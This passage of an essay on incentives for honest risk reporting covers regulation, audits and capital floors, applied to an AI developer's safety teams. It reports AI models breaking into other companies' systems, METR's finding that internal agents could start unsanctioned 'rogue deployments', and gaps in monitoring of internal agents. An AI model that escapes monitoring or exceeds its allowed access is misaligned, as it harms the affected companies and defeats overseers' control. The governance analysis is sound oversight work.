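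Earlier experiments found more favorable results for the Groves scheme. According to Arnold and colleagues, one from 1994 found more truthful reports under it than under Weitzman's scheme, and one from 1990 found 48% truthful reports, more than under pay based on a division's own profit. A third, from 2000, found that people misreported less when they were paid on their own division's profit and another player could audit them. None of the rival schemes in those studies was designed for divisions that compete for a resource. Together, the experiments suggest that a truth-inducing formula makes reports somewhat more truthful, but that half or more of them may still be false.

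### Ofgem's menu for energy networks

The fullest real-world test comes from Ofgem, which regulates Britain's gas and electricity networks. These companies are local monopolies, so Ofgem decides in advance how much each may spend at its customers' expense. A company that spends less than this keeps part of the saving, so it gains by forecasting high costs. It also knows much more about those costs than Ofgem does.

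Between 2005 and 2021, Ofgem tried to solve this with the Information Quality Incentive. The Competition and Markets Authority, which hears appeals against Ofgem, explains the scheme in *British Gas Trading Limited* (2015). A company's forecast counted for a quarter of its spending allowance, and Ofgem's own view of efficient costs made up the rest. The forecast also determined what share of any saving the company would keep or of any overspend it would bear, and the payment or penalty it received at the start. The table shows the terms for electricity distribution in 2014, for a company that expects to spend exactly what Ofgem considers efficient, here set at 100.

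| Company's forecast | Allowance | Share of savings kept | Initial payment | Company's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 97.5 | 65% | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 102.5 | 55% | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 105 | 50% | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| 130 | 107.5 | 45% | −3.9 | −0.6 |

The initial payment makes the honest forecast of 100 the company's best choice. Without it, the company would do best by forecasting 130. Honest forecasts are also best for companies that expect to spend other amounts. A company that expects low costs wants to keep a large share of its savings, while one that expects high costs prefers a bigger allowance and a smaller share of any overspend.

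But a company loses little by exaggerating slightly. Forecasting 110 instead of 100 costs it only about 0.2, because the loss grows with the square of the exaggeration, as under the quadratic scoring rule. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) gives the example of a gas distribution company that forecast £105 million, spent £85 million and lost just £0.3 million because of its inaccurate forecast.

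An incentive this weak works only if the forecast has no other effect, but Ofgem based its own view of efficient costs partly on what the companies told it. On the terms in the table, if a forecast of 110 raised Ofgem's view from 100 to 100.5, the company would do better than by telling the truth.

The results were poor. In the 2014 settlement, all five groups of companies under the scheme forecast spending 3.8% to 13.4% more than Ofgem thought efficient. UK Power Networks, whose forecast was the highest relative to Ofgem's figure, stood to lose about £345 million if it spent what it had forecast and to gain £75 million if it spent what Ofgem thought it should. High forecasts alone don't prove exaggeration, since the companies may have been inefficient. But by 2018, forecasts across Ofgem's energy sectors were between 1% and 23% higher than what companies then expected to spend, depending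 on the sector and group. Ofgem accepted that real savings might explain part of the gap.

Ofgem also changed the terms after the companies had submitted their plans. It had said that a company would break even if it forecast the efficient level of costs and then spent that amount. Later it lowered its estimate of efficient costs, which left no group in line for a reward, so it moved the break-even point to 2.9% above the efficient level. This cost customers about £290 million. British Gas appealed, arguing that the change could not improve plans already submitted and would lead companies to expect the same leniency next time. Ofgem answered that companies would be less candid in future if good forecasts earned nothing. The competition authority partly upheld the appeal and cut the companies' revenue by around £105 million, according to the consultancy Oxera's *Electricity distribution*.

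Ofgem dropped the scheme in its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), mainly because the scheme needs a view of costs independent of the company's, which Ofgem did not have for gas networks and electricity transmission. Ofgem also called the scheme complex and often misunderstood. Some respondents thought companies would have responded better if they had seen the detailed terms before writing their plans, but Ofgem doubted that this would have been enough.

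The replacement gives companies a stronger incentive to save where Ofgem can estimate costs independently. In the next round, companies kept 50% of savings on those costs and 15% on others. A separate Business Plan Incentive rewarded or penalised companies for their plans by up to 2% of allowed spending. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024) lists results ranging from a penalty of £64 million to a reward of £22 million, and records that some network companies asked for the old scheme back. For the following round, Ofgem set the maximum reward or penalty at 0.6 percentage points of the return on equity. Oxera reports that six of the eight companies received rewards and that no reward or penalty exceeded 0.118 points, about a fifth of the maximum.

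Two network companies complained that this makes incentives weakest where they matter most, which is where costs are most uncertain. They have a point, but a strong reward based on a number the company has influenced mainly rewards the company for influencing it. An AI developer would face the same choice. It could attach large stakes to a menu for risks that an outside panel can estimate from its own evidence, and should probably keep stakes small elsewhere.

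### Naming one's own maximum loss

In the 1990s, Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, economists at the Federal Reserve, proposed a menu for banks that needs no independent estimate. Under their pre-commitment approach, a bank names the most it expects to lose on trading over a set period and holds that much capital. If it loses more, it pays a penalty. The regulator doesn't have to approve or even understand the bank's model.

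The bank balances the cost of capital against the risk of a fine. Suppose each dollar of capital costs it 2 cents a quarter, and the fine is $2 for every dollar of loss above the commitment. Adding a dollar to the commitment is worthwhile if the chance that losses will exceed it is more than 1% (0.02 divided by 2). The bank therefore commits to the loss it has a 1% chance of exceeding, which is its true 99% value at risk for the quarter. If the fine were 50 cents per dollar, the bank would accept a 4% chance of exceeding its commitment.

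The weakness is that the bank owes the fine just after losing a lot of money. A bank with $50 million left can't pay a $200 million fine, so the last $150 million doesn't deter it, and its owners may prefer to commit to very little and gamble. The banks that understated their value at risk most were those short of capital, so a fine would deter them least. Regulators kept the model-based rules instead.

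An AI developer would have the same problem with serious breaches, but it could use pre-commitment for near misses. Suppose a team states the maximum number of near misses it expects next quarter. It gives up 2 units of compute for extra monitoring for each near miss in that number, and 20 units for each one that occurs above it. If near misses happen independently at a steady rate, a team that averages four per quarter would do best to state seven, and a team that averages one would do best to state two.

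If the riskier team also named two, its expected cost would rise from about 16 units to 46. The developer could quadruple both rates so that this lie cost about 120 units, enough to outweigh a 100-unit stake. A team that had named seven would then pay 240 units on top of its monitoring costs even if it had ten near misses, and it could afford that. A scoring rule for breaches would be far less practical because it would require penalties of many thousands of units. Lies near a threshold would still be hard to deter, though. If the team could keep its compute by naming five instead of seven, the lie would cost it only about 10 units, even at the higher rates.

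Any such charge also has to leave the team noticeably worse off. If managers quietly top up a team's compute after a bad quarter because its model is important, the team will learn to ignore the charge. But taking so much compute that the team can't do its safety work would also be a mistake. Groves conceded that the theory treats even a tiny reward as enough to change behaviour, and he set aside the question of how strong the reward should be. A charge on next quarter's compute may mean little to an engineer who plans to change teams before then.

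### Targets that tighten after a good year

All of these menus depend on the terms staying fixed. Soviet planners tended to base next year's target on this year's output, which economists call the ratchet. Suppose the developer does the same to the safety team. After the team closes 40 findings, the developer raises the tentative target from 30 to 40 and leaves the tentative bonus at 60. The team earned 80 in the first quarter, but closing 40 again earns only 60, the same as it would have earned by closing 30 every quarter. The team gets the extra 20 only once, even though it has to close ten more findings each quarter.

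The Soviet reform was meant to reduce this problem by fixing the terms for a whole five-year plan. Weitzman thought the longer wait before the terms changed would reduce the problem but not eliminate it, and he wasn't sure the planners would keep to the terms. Grigoriadis, in lecture slides on the scheme, says the scheme failed in practice because of the ratchet. However, Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, dispute the conventional view that managers under a ratchet produce less than they could.

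Ofgem has a ratchet too, since it lists companies' actual past spending among the evidence it can use to set new allowances. It would be odd to ignore such good evidence, just as it would be odd for an AI developer to ignore that its training team has reported few near misses for two years. A lower limit might be sensible, but a team that expects one has a reason to name a higher number of near misses than it needs, and perhaps to let a few happen. A five-year promise would be hard to keep because AI models change so quickly, but the developer could fix the terms for a year or two and announce in advance how it will revise them. For example, it could use the record of all teams together, so that no team's honest reporting changes its own target much.

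### Pricing risk in one unit

A developer can use a menu to compare claims only if they are in the same unit. The safety team's 40 findings might include 38 spelling mistakes in warning messages and two ways out of the test environment. Weitzman assumed a fixed mix of products, but a team that chooses its own mix will close whichever findings are quickest to close. The developer could weight findings by how much risk they remove, but somebody would then have to estimate that risk.

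The Groves rule needs a common unit even more. Suppose a safety team says that 100 units of compute would cut the risk of a serious breach from 6% to 1%, and the training team says that the same compute is worth 100 units of value to it. If a breach does 3,333 units of harm on the same scale, the risk reduction is worth 167 and the safety team should get the compute. If a breach does 1,500 units of harm, the reduction is worth only 75 and the training team should keep it. The managers who set the harm figure therefore decide which team gets the compute, and both teams have reason to lobby them over that figure.

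The safety team also doesn't receive the 167 units, because the benefit goes to the whole company and the public. The Groves rule requires each team to gain from what it actually achieves. If the developer credits the safety team with the risk reduction it claims, the team can cover any charge by claiming more. If the developer credits only what it can measure, it must again wait for breaches, which seldom happen. The rule works well for dividing compute between two teams that both want to train models, but much less well for dividing it between training and safety.

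Energy networks price risk in money. Ofgem requires companies to use the Network Asset Risk Metric, which combines an asset's condition with the consequences of its failure, making it possible to compare the benefit of replacing a transformer with that of replacing a switch. Ofgem still found that companies needed common models of how likely equipment is to fail, so that the same repair would count for the same amount everywhere. It wants the shared methods ready by April 2027 and is considering yearly audits, possibly with independent inspections, of how consistently companies judge the condition of their equipment. An AI developer's price for a percentage point of breach risk will rest mostly on judgement for some time, because it has only a handful of models, each unlike the last, while a network company has inspected thousands of similar assets for decades.

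## Audits, penalties and credit for self-reporting

An audit compares a report with the evidence the team had when writing it, so a developer can check whether the team was honest without waiting for a breach. The developer can also run as many audits as it is willing to pay for, but it can't choose how often breaches happen.

### What a lie has to cost

The training team keeps 100 units of compute if it reports less than 3% instead of the 6% it believes. Suppose the developer audits a random 10% of such reports, and an audit always exposes a false one. A team that gets caught gives back the 100 units and pays a penalty on top. The lie then has a 90% chance of gaining 100 units and a 10% chance of losing the penalty, so it stops paying once

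0.1 × penalty = 0.9 × 100

which makes the penalty 900 units. If an audit exposes only half of false reports, a lying team gets caught 5% of the time, and the penalty has to be 1,900. In general,

penalty = gain × (1 − chance of getting caught) / chance of getting caught

| Share of low reports audited | Penalty if audits expose every false report | Penalty if audits expose half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,900 | 3,900 |
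| 10% | 900 | 1,900 |
| 20% | 400 | 900 |
| 50% | 100 | 300 |

The team's allocation of 500 units a quarter limits how far the developer can rely on heavy penalties instead of frequent audits. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that large penalties are cheaper than frequent inspections, which suggests auditing rarely and punishing heavily. If the most the developer can take is the next quarter's allocation, the chance of catching a false report that gains 100 units must be at least 100 ÷ (100 + 500), or about 17% (20% if the returned 100 units count towards the 500). A developer with 12 such teams would need about two audits a quarter, or four if audits miss half of false reports.

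That is a much smaller burden than under the scoring rules, where a team that falsely reported 3% had to lose about 6,000 units after a breach. Scoring rules also take units from honest teams that are unlucky, which audits mostly avoid.

The detection rate is the weak point, because an auditor can't look up what the team believed. A lie may leave a message or test result that contradicts the register, but a convenient method or self-serving judgement usually leaves no such evidence. If an audit exposes only one in ten of the false reports it examines, auditing 10% of reports catches 1% of the false ones, and the penalty would have to be 9,900 units. Setting the method in advance helps, since an auditor can check whether the team followed it.

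Suppose auditors wrongly condemn one in 20 of the honest low reports they check. With a 10% audit rate and a penalty of 900, an honest team would lose 1,000 units about once in 200 quarters. A developer with 12 teams would therefore punish an innocent one about every four years, and everyone would hear about it. Wrongful punishment would be far more common if teams were penalized for wrong estimates, instead of for hiding results or departing from the agreed method.

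Only reports that benefit the team making them need auditing. These are estimates under 3% for the training team, and estimates of 3% or more for a safety team that gets the compute. The developer has to keep auditing even when audits find nothing wrong. If the penalties work, nearly every audit will confirm the report, and a manager short of staff will want to cancel the next one. Announcing the audit rate and drawing the entries by lot in front of the teams would make audits harder to cancel.

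### Checking only the claims that matter

Some developers will not want to fine their own staff. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) works out how to allocate a resource when checking a claim is expensive and the only punishment for a false claim is not getting the resource.

Suppose a training team and a safety team both want the same block of compute, whatever its value to the developer. Each team's use of the block could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the developer, with every value equally likely, and only that team knows the figure. Checking one team's figure costs the developer 8.

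Under the best rule, one team is the favoured agent and gets the block without a check unless the other team claims a value of 40 or more. If that happens, the developer checks the team with the higher claim and gives it the block if the claim is true, or gives the block to the other team if it is false. Neither team can gain by exaggerating, because a false claim can only lead to a check that exposes it.

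The cut-off is 40 because that is where the average gain from a check equals its cost of 8. When the challenger's value is *b*, choosing the better team instead of the favoured one gains the developer *b*²/200 on average, which is 8 when *b* is 40 and less for smaller claims. After subtracting the cost of checks, the developer averages about 61 under this rule, compared with 59 if it checks the higher claim every time and 50 if it never checks.

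If the teams are otherwise alike, the favoured team should be the one whose claims are harder to check. At an AI developer that is probably the safety team, because the benefit of safeguards is mostly breaches that don't happen. If nobody could check the safety team's claim at all, the developer should assume its average value of 50, and give the block to the training team only when a check confirms a value of at least 58. The training team, whose results are easier to verify, then bears the burden of proof. Managers still have to decide what range of values is plausible for safety work, and both teams will lobby them about it.

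### When inspection makes people less curious

Audits can also reduce what a team knows. In *Regulating a model* (2019), Yaron Leitner and Bilge Yilmaz study a bank that can build several risk models and choose which to show its regulator. The regulator can discover the others by inspecting the bank, but more inspection gives the bank less reason to build models that might produce unwelcome results. Heavy inspection can therefore leave both the bank and the regulator knowing less about the bank's risk.

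For example, suppose the training team could run an extra test of its containment. The result would be worth 30 units to the team's own work, but there is a 40% chance that it will be bad, and the team loses 100 units if management hears of a bad result. If inspectors are certain to find the result, the team's expected loss is 40 units, so it won't run the test. If they find it 70% of the time, the expected loss is 28 units, so the team runs the test. Management then has a 28% chance of learning about a problem, compared with no chance if inspectors always find the result.

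Leitner and Yilmaz find that heavy inspection is best when the bank's own gain from knowing more is either very large or very small. If the gain is very large, the bank will investigate anyway. If it is very small, inspections would have to be so light to keep the bank investigating that the regulator would rarely see what the bank found.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by making certain tests compulsory and treating a missing result as a failed audit. This works for tests that somebody thought of beforehand, but not for those that occur to one engineer later, which may be the ones that find new problems.

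### Credit for coming forward

A team that has filed a false report, or has discovered that an honest one was wrong, should have a reason to say so before an audit. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that an authority can provide that reason without encouraging offences, by charging people who confess the amount they could expect to pay on average if they stayed silent, or slightly less. Breaking the rule is then hardly more attractive than before, and the authority saves the cost of investigating those who confess.

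With a 10% audit rate, certain detection and a penalty of 900 units, a team that gained 100 units of compute from a false report and stays silent has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 units, or 100 on average. A team that confesses and returns the compute also loses 100, so the developer could waive the entire penalty for teams that come forward. If the developer raised the penalty to 1,000, a silent team would lose 110 units on average. Confessing would then be strictly better than staying silent, and lying would still gain nothing. If teams could keep the compute after confessing, they would do best to lie first and confess later.

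The offer also has to end before the developer announces which entries it will audit. Otherwise a team could lie, wait for the announcement, and confess only if its entry was selected. It would have a 90% chance of keeping the 100 units and would never be penalized.

Aviation has used a version of this for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 and handed it to NASA the next year because pilots were more likely to confide in an agency that couldn't punish them.

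NASA removes names from pilots' safety reports before sharing them. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA can still record the violation but normally imposes no fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

AI developers had a problem like United and TWA's in 2026. Besides the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, one of Meta's models got into another company's systems during a hacking test, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). A shared, confidential channel might have carried a warning from one company to the next, but some of the incidents initially went undetected, so no one could have reported them right away.

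Voluntary reports can't show how often something happens, because a rise in the number of reports may only mean that people trust the reporting system more. Engineers also won't volunteer a near miss if their team loses 20 units for every one above its stated number. A developer that wants both voluntary reports and charges for near misses should base the charges on near misses that monitoring staff count independently, and keep the confidential reports away from anyone who sets budgets.

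### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors also have a stake in what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative in an experiment covering 473 factories over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For about half of the factories, picked at random, a lottery assigned the auditor, a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, and engineers checked some of the measurements by repeating them. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

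Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the factory wasn't paying them. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution, which suggests they had expected the old audits to do them no harm.

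The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the pooled fee, the repeat measurements or the accuracy pay. The repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy, because nobody can measure a 6% chance of a breach the way an engineer can go back and re-measure the smoke from a chimney.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture looks more like the old system than the new one. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic to test its newest models and safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the work directly. It said the money ought to come from a pooled or government source, but that neither exists yet. Accenture is already the largest user of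 Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. Being such a small share offers some protection, but perhaps not much. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, and Andersen still approved accounts that concealed a huge fraud. The partners who work with a client may depend on it far more than their firm does.

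METR has a different kind of stake, because it needs access to developers' models but doesn't need their fees. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to the short testing periods and limited access that evaluators complain about. Some testers had only days with a model, when they once had weeks.

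Gyges (2026) asks *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that METR isn't independent by the standards of accountancy. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges is right that METR lacks the powers of a bank supervisor, but an evaluator without legal powers can still put embarrassing facts on record, and METR has done so.

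### What outside evaluators have been able to see

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, have done most of the early ones. The table also includes METR's review of four companies. METR had unusual access for that review, but its staff weren't embedded in all four.

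| Period in 2026 | Subject | Evaluators | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to March | Internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | METR, over a one-month window | Companies could withdraw without anyone announcing it |
| March | Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents | One METR employee for three weeks | Covered only some of the monitoring systems |
| July to August | The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face | METR and Redwood Research, on site for six days | Evaluators couldn't query the model or get infrastructure data directly |
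| August to October | How much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic | A small METR team for 11 weeks | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| Published in October | OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents | One METR and one Redwood employee for three weeks | Covered only monitoring |

Both monitoring exercises found weaknesses that the companies hadn't known about. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

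The four participating companies gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't have made them very hard to stop.

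The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. But METR let any company leave silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. Companies with the worst findings have the most reason to leave. METR also admits that it had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, partly to maintain good working relationships. This admission is good evidence that dependence on access affects what an evaluator publishes, even when the companies don't pay it.

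The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the speed-up in the company's research below the factor of two in its threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it seemed plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

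The public version contained nothing false, but it reported only which side of the company's own threshold its estimate was on. The estimate was just below the threshold, which outsiders learned because someone else had read the original. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In its review of the February report, METR had complained that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before automating it completely, which became the main question by the autumn.

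Even with good access, METR's estimate left a lot of room for judgement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. An auditor who tried to punish Anthropic for writing "not yet by a factor of 2" would have struggled to prove the statement wrong.

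Outsiders can't settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, and METR was free to state its overall conclusions and to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence behind them. But readers still have to take METR's word for much of the argument, as they previously had to take Anthropic's. They are better off, since METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but they can't check that part of the argument for mistakes.

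### Making access permanent

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team ongoing, employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six people, with desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices. METR will publish its results, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity group, as an evaluator. The update states the principle that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's contract and METR's need for Anthropic's permission to work in its offices are both in tension with this principle.

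Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research group GovAI, recommend that these assessments run continuously. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk work, and the developer should give a reason whenever it refuses a request. At a minimum, evaluators should examine how the developer monitors its internal AI agents, what it lets those agents do, and whether its models are aligned. Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers when a redaction affects the conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the board and, if the board failed to deal with them, eventually to a government body.

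These recommendations would fix many of the problems in the table. Continuous access raises the chance of catching a false report without requiring a higher penalty. But Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses as one way to reassure nervous companies. These clauses would let a developer withdraw before publication, which would bring back the silent exit. Announcing every assessment when it begins would be a simple safeguard, because the public would then know if a report was missing.

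They are more persuasive about why companies are nervous. While assessments are voluntary, a developer that takes part risks bad publicity and lawsuits that it could avoid by refusing. After a data breach at Capital One, a US court made the bank hand over its security consultant's report. A developer that expects this has a reason to keep its evaluators away from anything damaging, much like Leitner and Yilmaz's bank. Some legal protection for findings that a company discloses and corrects promptly might help, provided it didn't cover harm to other people.

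Charnock and colleagues also suggest that evaluators should have to wait before joining a competitor, to protect trade secrets. A related US rule bars certain senior bank examiners from paid work for a bank they supervised until a year has passed. The banking rule is more useful for honest reporting, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company they evaluate has a reason to be lenient.

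Cotra worries that it is too early to talk about auditing, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about loss-of-control risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. That seems right for broad ratings such as "very low", but an auditor can do more with a register entry that defines the breach, gives a probability and names the tests behind it. It may be impossible to know whether the probability is correct, but an auditor can establish whether the team ran the tests it listed and whether it left out any results.

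### Auditors inside the company

None of these outside assessments was designed to find out whether a team had skewed its estimate to keep its compute, and none carried a penalty for doing so. If a team caught lying only has to give back the 100 units, it ends up no worse off than if it had reported honestly, so audits would have to catch every false report to remove the temptation.

An internal audit department would be better placed to deal with this. It belongs to the company but reports to the board, so the managers whose work it examines don't control what it reports. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out that listed companies and banks routinely have such departments, while the checks that AI developers commission mostly concern individual models or computer security. They divide the possible work into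 three levels: the models themselves, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and the way the company makes decisions.

Checks on models give the most direct evidence about danger, but they are expensive, delay releases and go out of date quickly. Checks on decision-making are cheaper, stay valid for longer and are mostly the right kind for testing whether a risk register is honest. An auditor could find out whether the team chose its method before seeing the results, whether anyone changed the entry after learning what the team would lose because of it, and who stood to gain. The auditor would need dated records and some interviews, but little specialist knowledge of AI.

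Annual audits would be too slow. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models appeared about every 110 days, so about three would be released between yearly audits. They discuss quarterly and continuous audits as alternatives. They favour having a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists, which makes it easier to limit who sees sensitive information.

Internal auditors are employees, and many would own shares in the company. This is a serious problem when the company is misleading the public, but less so when a team is misleading its managers, because the company as a whole usually gains from catching it. A developer therefore needs internal auditors for its teams' estimates and outside evaluators for its own published ones. Gomez and colleagues also warn that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders, where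 a board may be reluctant to back an auditor against the chief executive.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois has made outside audits compulsory for large AI developers. Its SB 315, like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. SB 315 also requires them to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with that section of the law (quoted in Charnock et al.). The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to judge whether its safeguards work.

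Developers can withdraw from the voluntary arrangements, but not from the annual audit. However, the audit checks compliance, so an auditor can confirm that a developer has published the required framework without asking whether the training team's estimate of 2% should have been 6%. The audit will reveal more if the framework is specific, but a developer that expects a strict auditor has a reason to keep it vague.

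The word "retain" may matter as much as "independent". If the developer picks and pays the auditor, Illinois will have the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The state could keep the same audit scope but assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a pool that developers fund, and have a second auditor repeat a sample of the work.

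## Limits that do not move with the estimate

Scoring rules, menus and audits are meant to keep a team honest when a lot depends on its report, but a developer can also make less depend on the report. If the training team has to give up 40 units of compute for safeguards whatever it reports, it gains less by reporting 2%. Bank regulators adopted such limits after many banks' own risk estimates turned out to be too low in the financial crisis.

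### Floors under a bank's own figures

A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each asset by its risk weight and adding up the results. In the simplest case, its capital requirement is 8% of that total. Under the output floor, as Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) words it, a bank must use the higher of the total from its approved models and 72.5% of the total from the regulators' standard weights.

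Suppose the standard weights give a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own models give €60 billion. It would need €4.8 billion of capital without the floor, but the floor raises the total it must use to €72.5 billion, so it needs €5.8 billion. If the bank shaded its estimates further to bring the modelled total down to €50 billion, it would still need €5.8 billion.

A bank whose honest total is €90 billion could still save €1.4 billion of capital by understating its estimates by 20%. Its total would fall to €72 billion, and the floor would raise it to €72.5 billion. The floor limits how much a bank can save this way, but it removes the temptation only for banks whose honest total is already below the floor.

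Because the floor applies to the bank's total, cautious estimates for one group of loans can offset a very low estimate for another. Input floors address this by setting minimums for individual figures that go into a model. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026) requires a bank to assume that it will lose at least 30% of the unsecured part of a partly secured retail loan if the borrower defaults, even if its own records suggest less. An earlier version of the rules set the figure at 25% by mistake. Capital for such a loan rises in proportion to the assumed loss, so the mistake would have lowered the minimum by a sixth. A bank can still understate any input that is above its floor.

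The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total assets, regardless of how risky those assets are. Basel III sets the minimum at 3%. If the bank in the example has assets of €200 billion, it needs €6 billion of capital, slightly more than under the output floor (leaving aside differences in what counts as capital). According to a blog post from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, banks hate the leverage ratio because it is harder to game than rules based on risk weights. That is plausible, since the calculation doesn't use the bank's models.

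### How a risk-blind minimum can make reports more truthful

Blum (2008), in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, shows how a rule that ignores banks' risk reports can improve those reports if supervisors have trouble identifying or punishing dishonest banks.

Suppose a risky bank should hold €8 billion of capital but can hold only €2 billion by claiming to be safe. Each billion it avoids holding is worth €100 million to its owners, partly because they can't lose more than they put in. If a bank with €2 billion of capital loses €5 billion, somebody else bears the other €3 billion. The lie is worth €600 million to the owners. Supervisors catch one such lie in five, and the most they can take is the bank's €2 billion of capital, so the expected penalty is €400 million, which is less than the lie is worth.

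If every bank must also hold at least €3 billion of capital, the lie saves only €5 billion of capital, worth €500 million. Supervisors can also take more from a bank they catch, so the expected penalty rises to €600 million and honesty becomes the more profitable choice. These figures are invented, but the two effects are Blum's. A higher minimum makes the owners bear more of the losses and gives supervisors more to confiscate.

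The minimum has to be higher when supervision is weaker. If supervisors in this example caught only one lie in ten, the minimum would have to be €4 billion. If they caught none, it would have to be €8 billion, and the report would no longer matter. The minimum also makes honest, safe banks hold more capital than their risks justify.

### Floors in Britain, the EU and the United States

The international timetable published by the Bank for International Settlements set the output floor at 50% in 2023, rising to 72.5% by 2028. Until then, supervisors may cap the resulting increase in a bank's risk-weighted assets at 25%.

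Britain is behind schedule, with the PRA's final rules taking effect on 1 January 2027 and those for models of trading risk a year later. According to *What is Basel 3.1?*, a guide by the software company Regnology, the floor will phase in until 2030. The PRA wants to reduce what the Basel Committee called a "worrying degree of variability" in banks' risk weights. It delayed the rules by a year partly because it didn't know when other major jurisdictions would adopt theirs.

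The EU wrote the 72.5% floor into law in 2024, according to *Basel III*, a guide from the trade body ISLA. It may soon soften the floor. The Commission has promised proposals on the floor and on the temporary relief for lending to companies without credit ratings, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Commission Communication on the Competitiveness of the Banking Sector*. The EU plans the reform by early 2027, according to Euronews' *EU plans banking reform by early 2027 to unlock billions in investment* (2026). Making the temporary relief permanent would cut requirements by 2033 more than the other options, according to Walker's *Rewriting the output floor* (2026).

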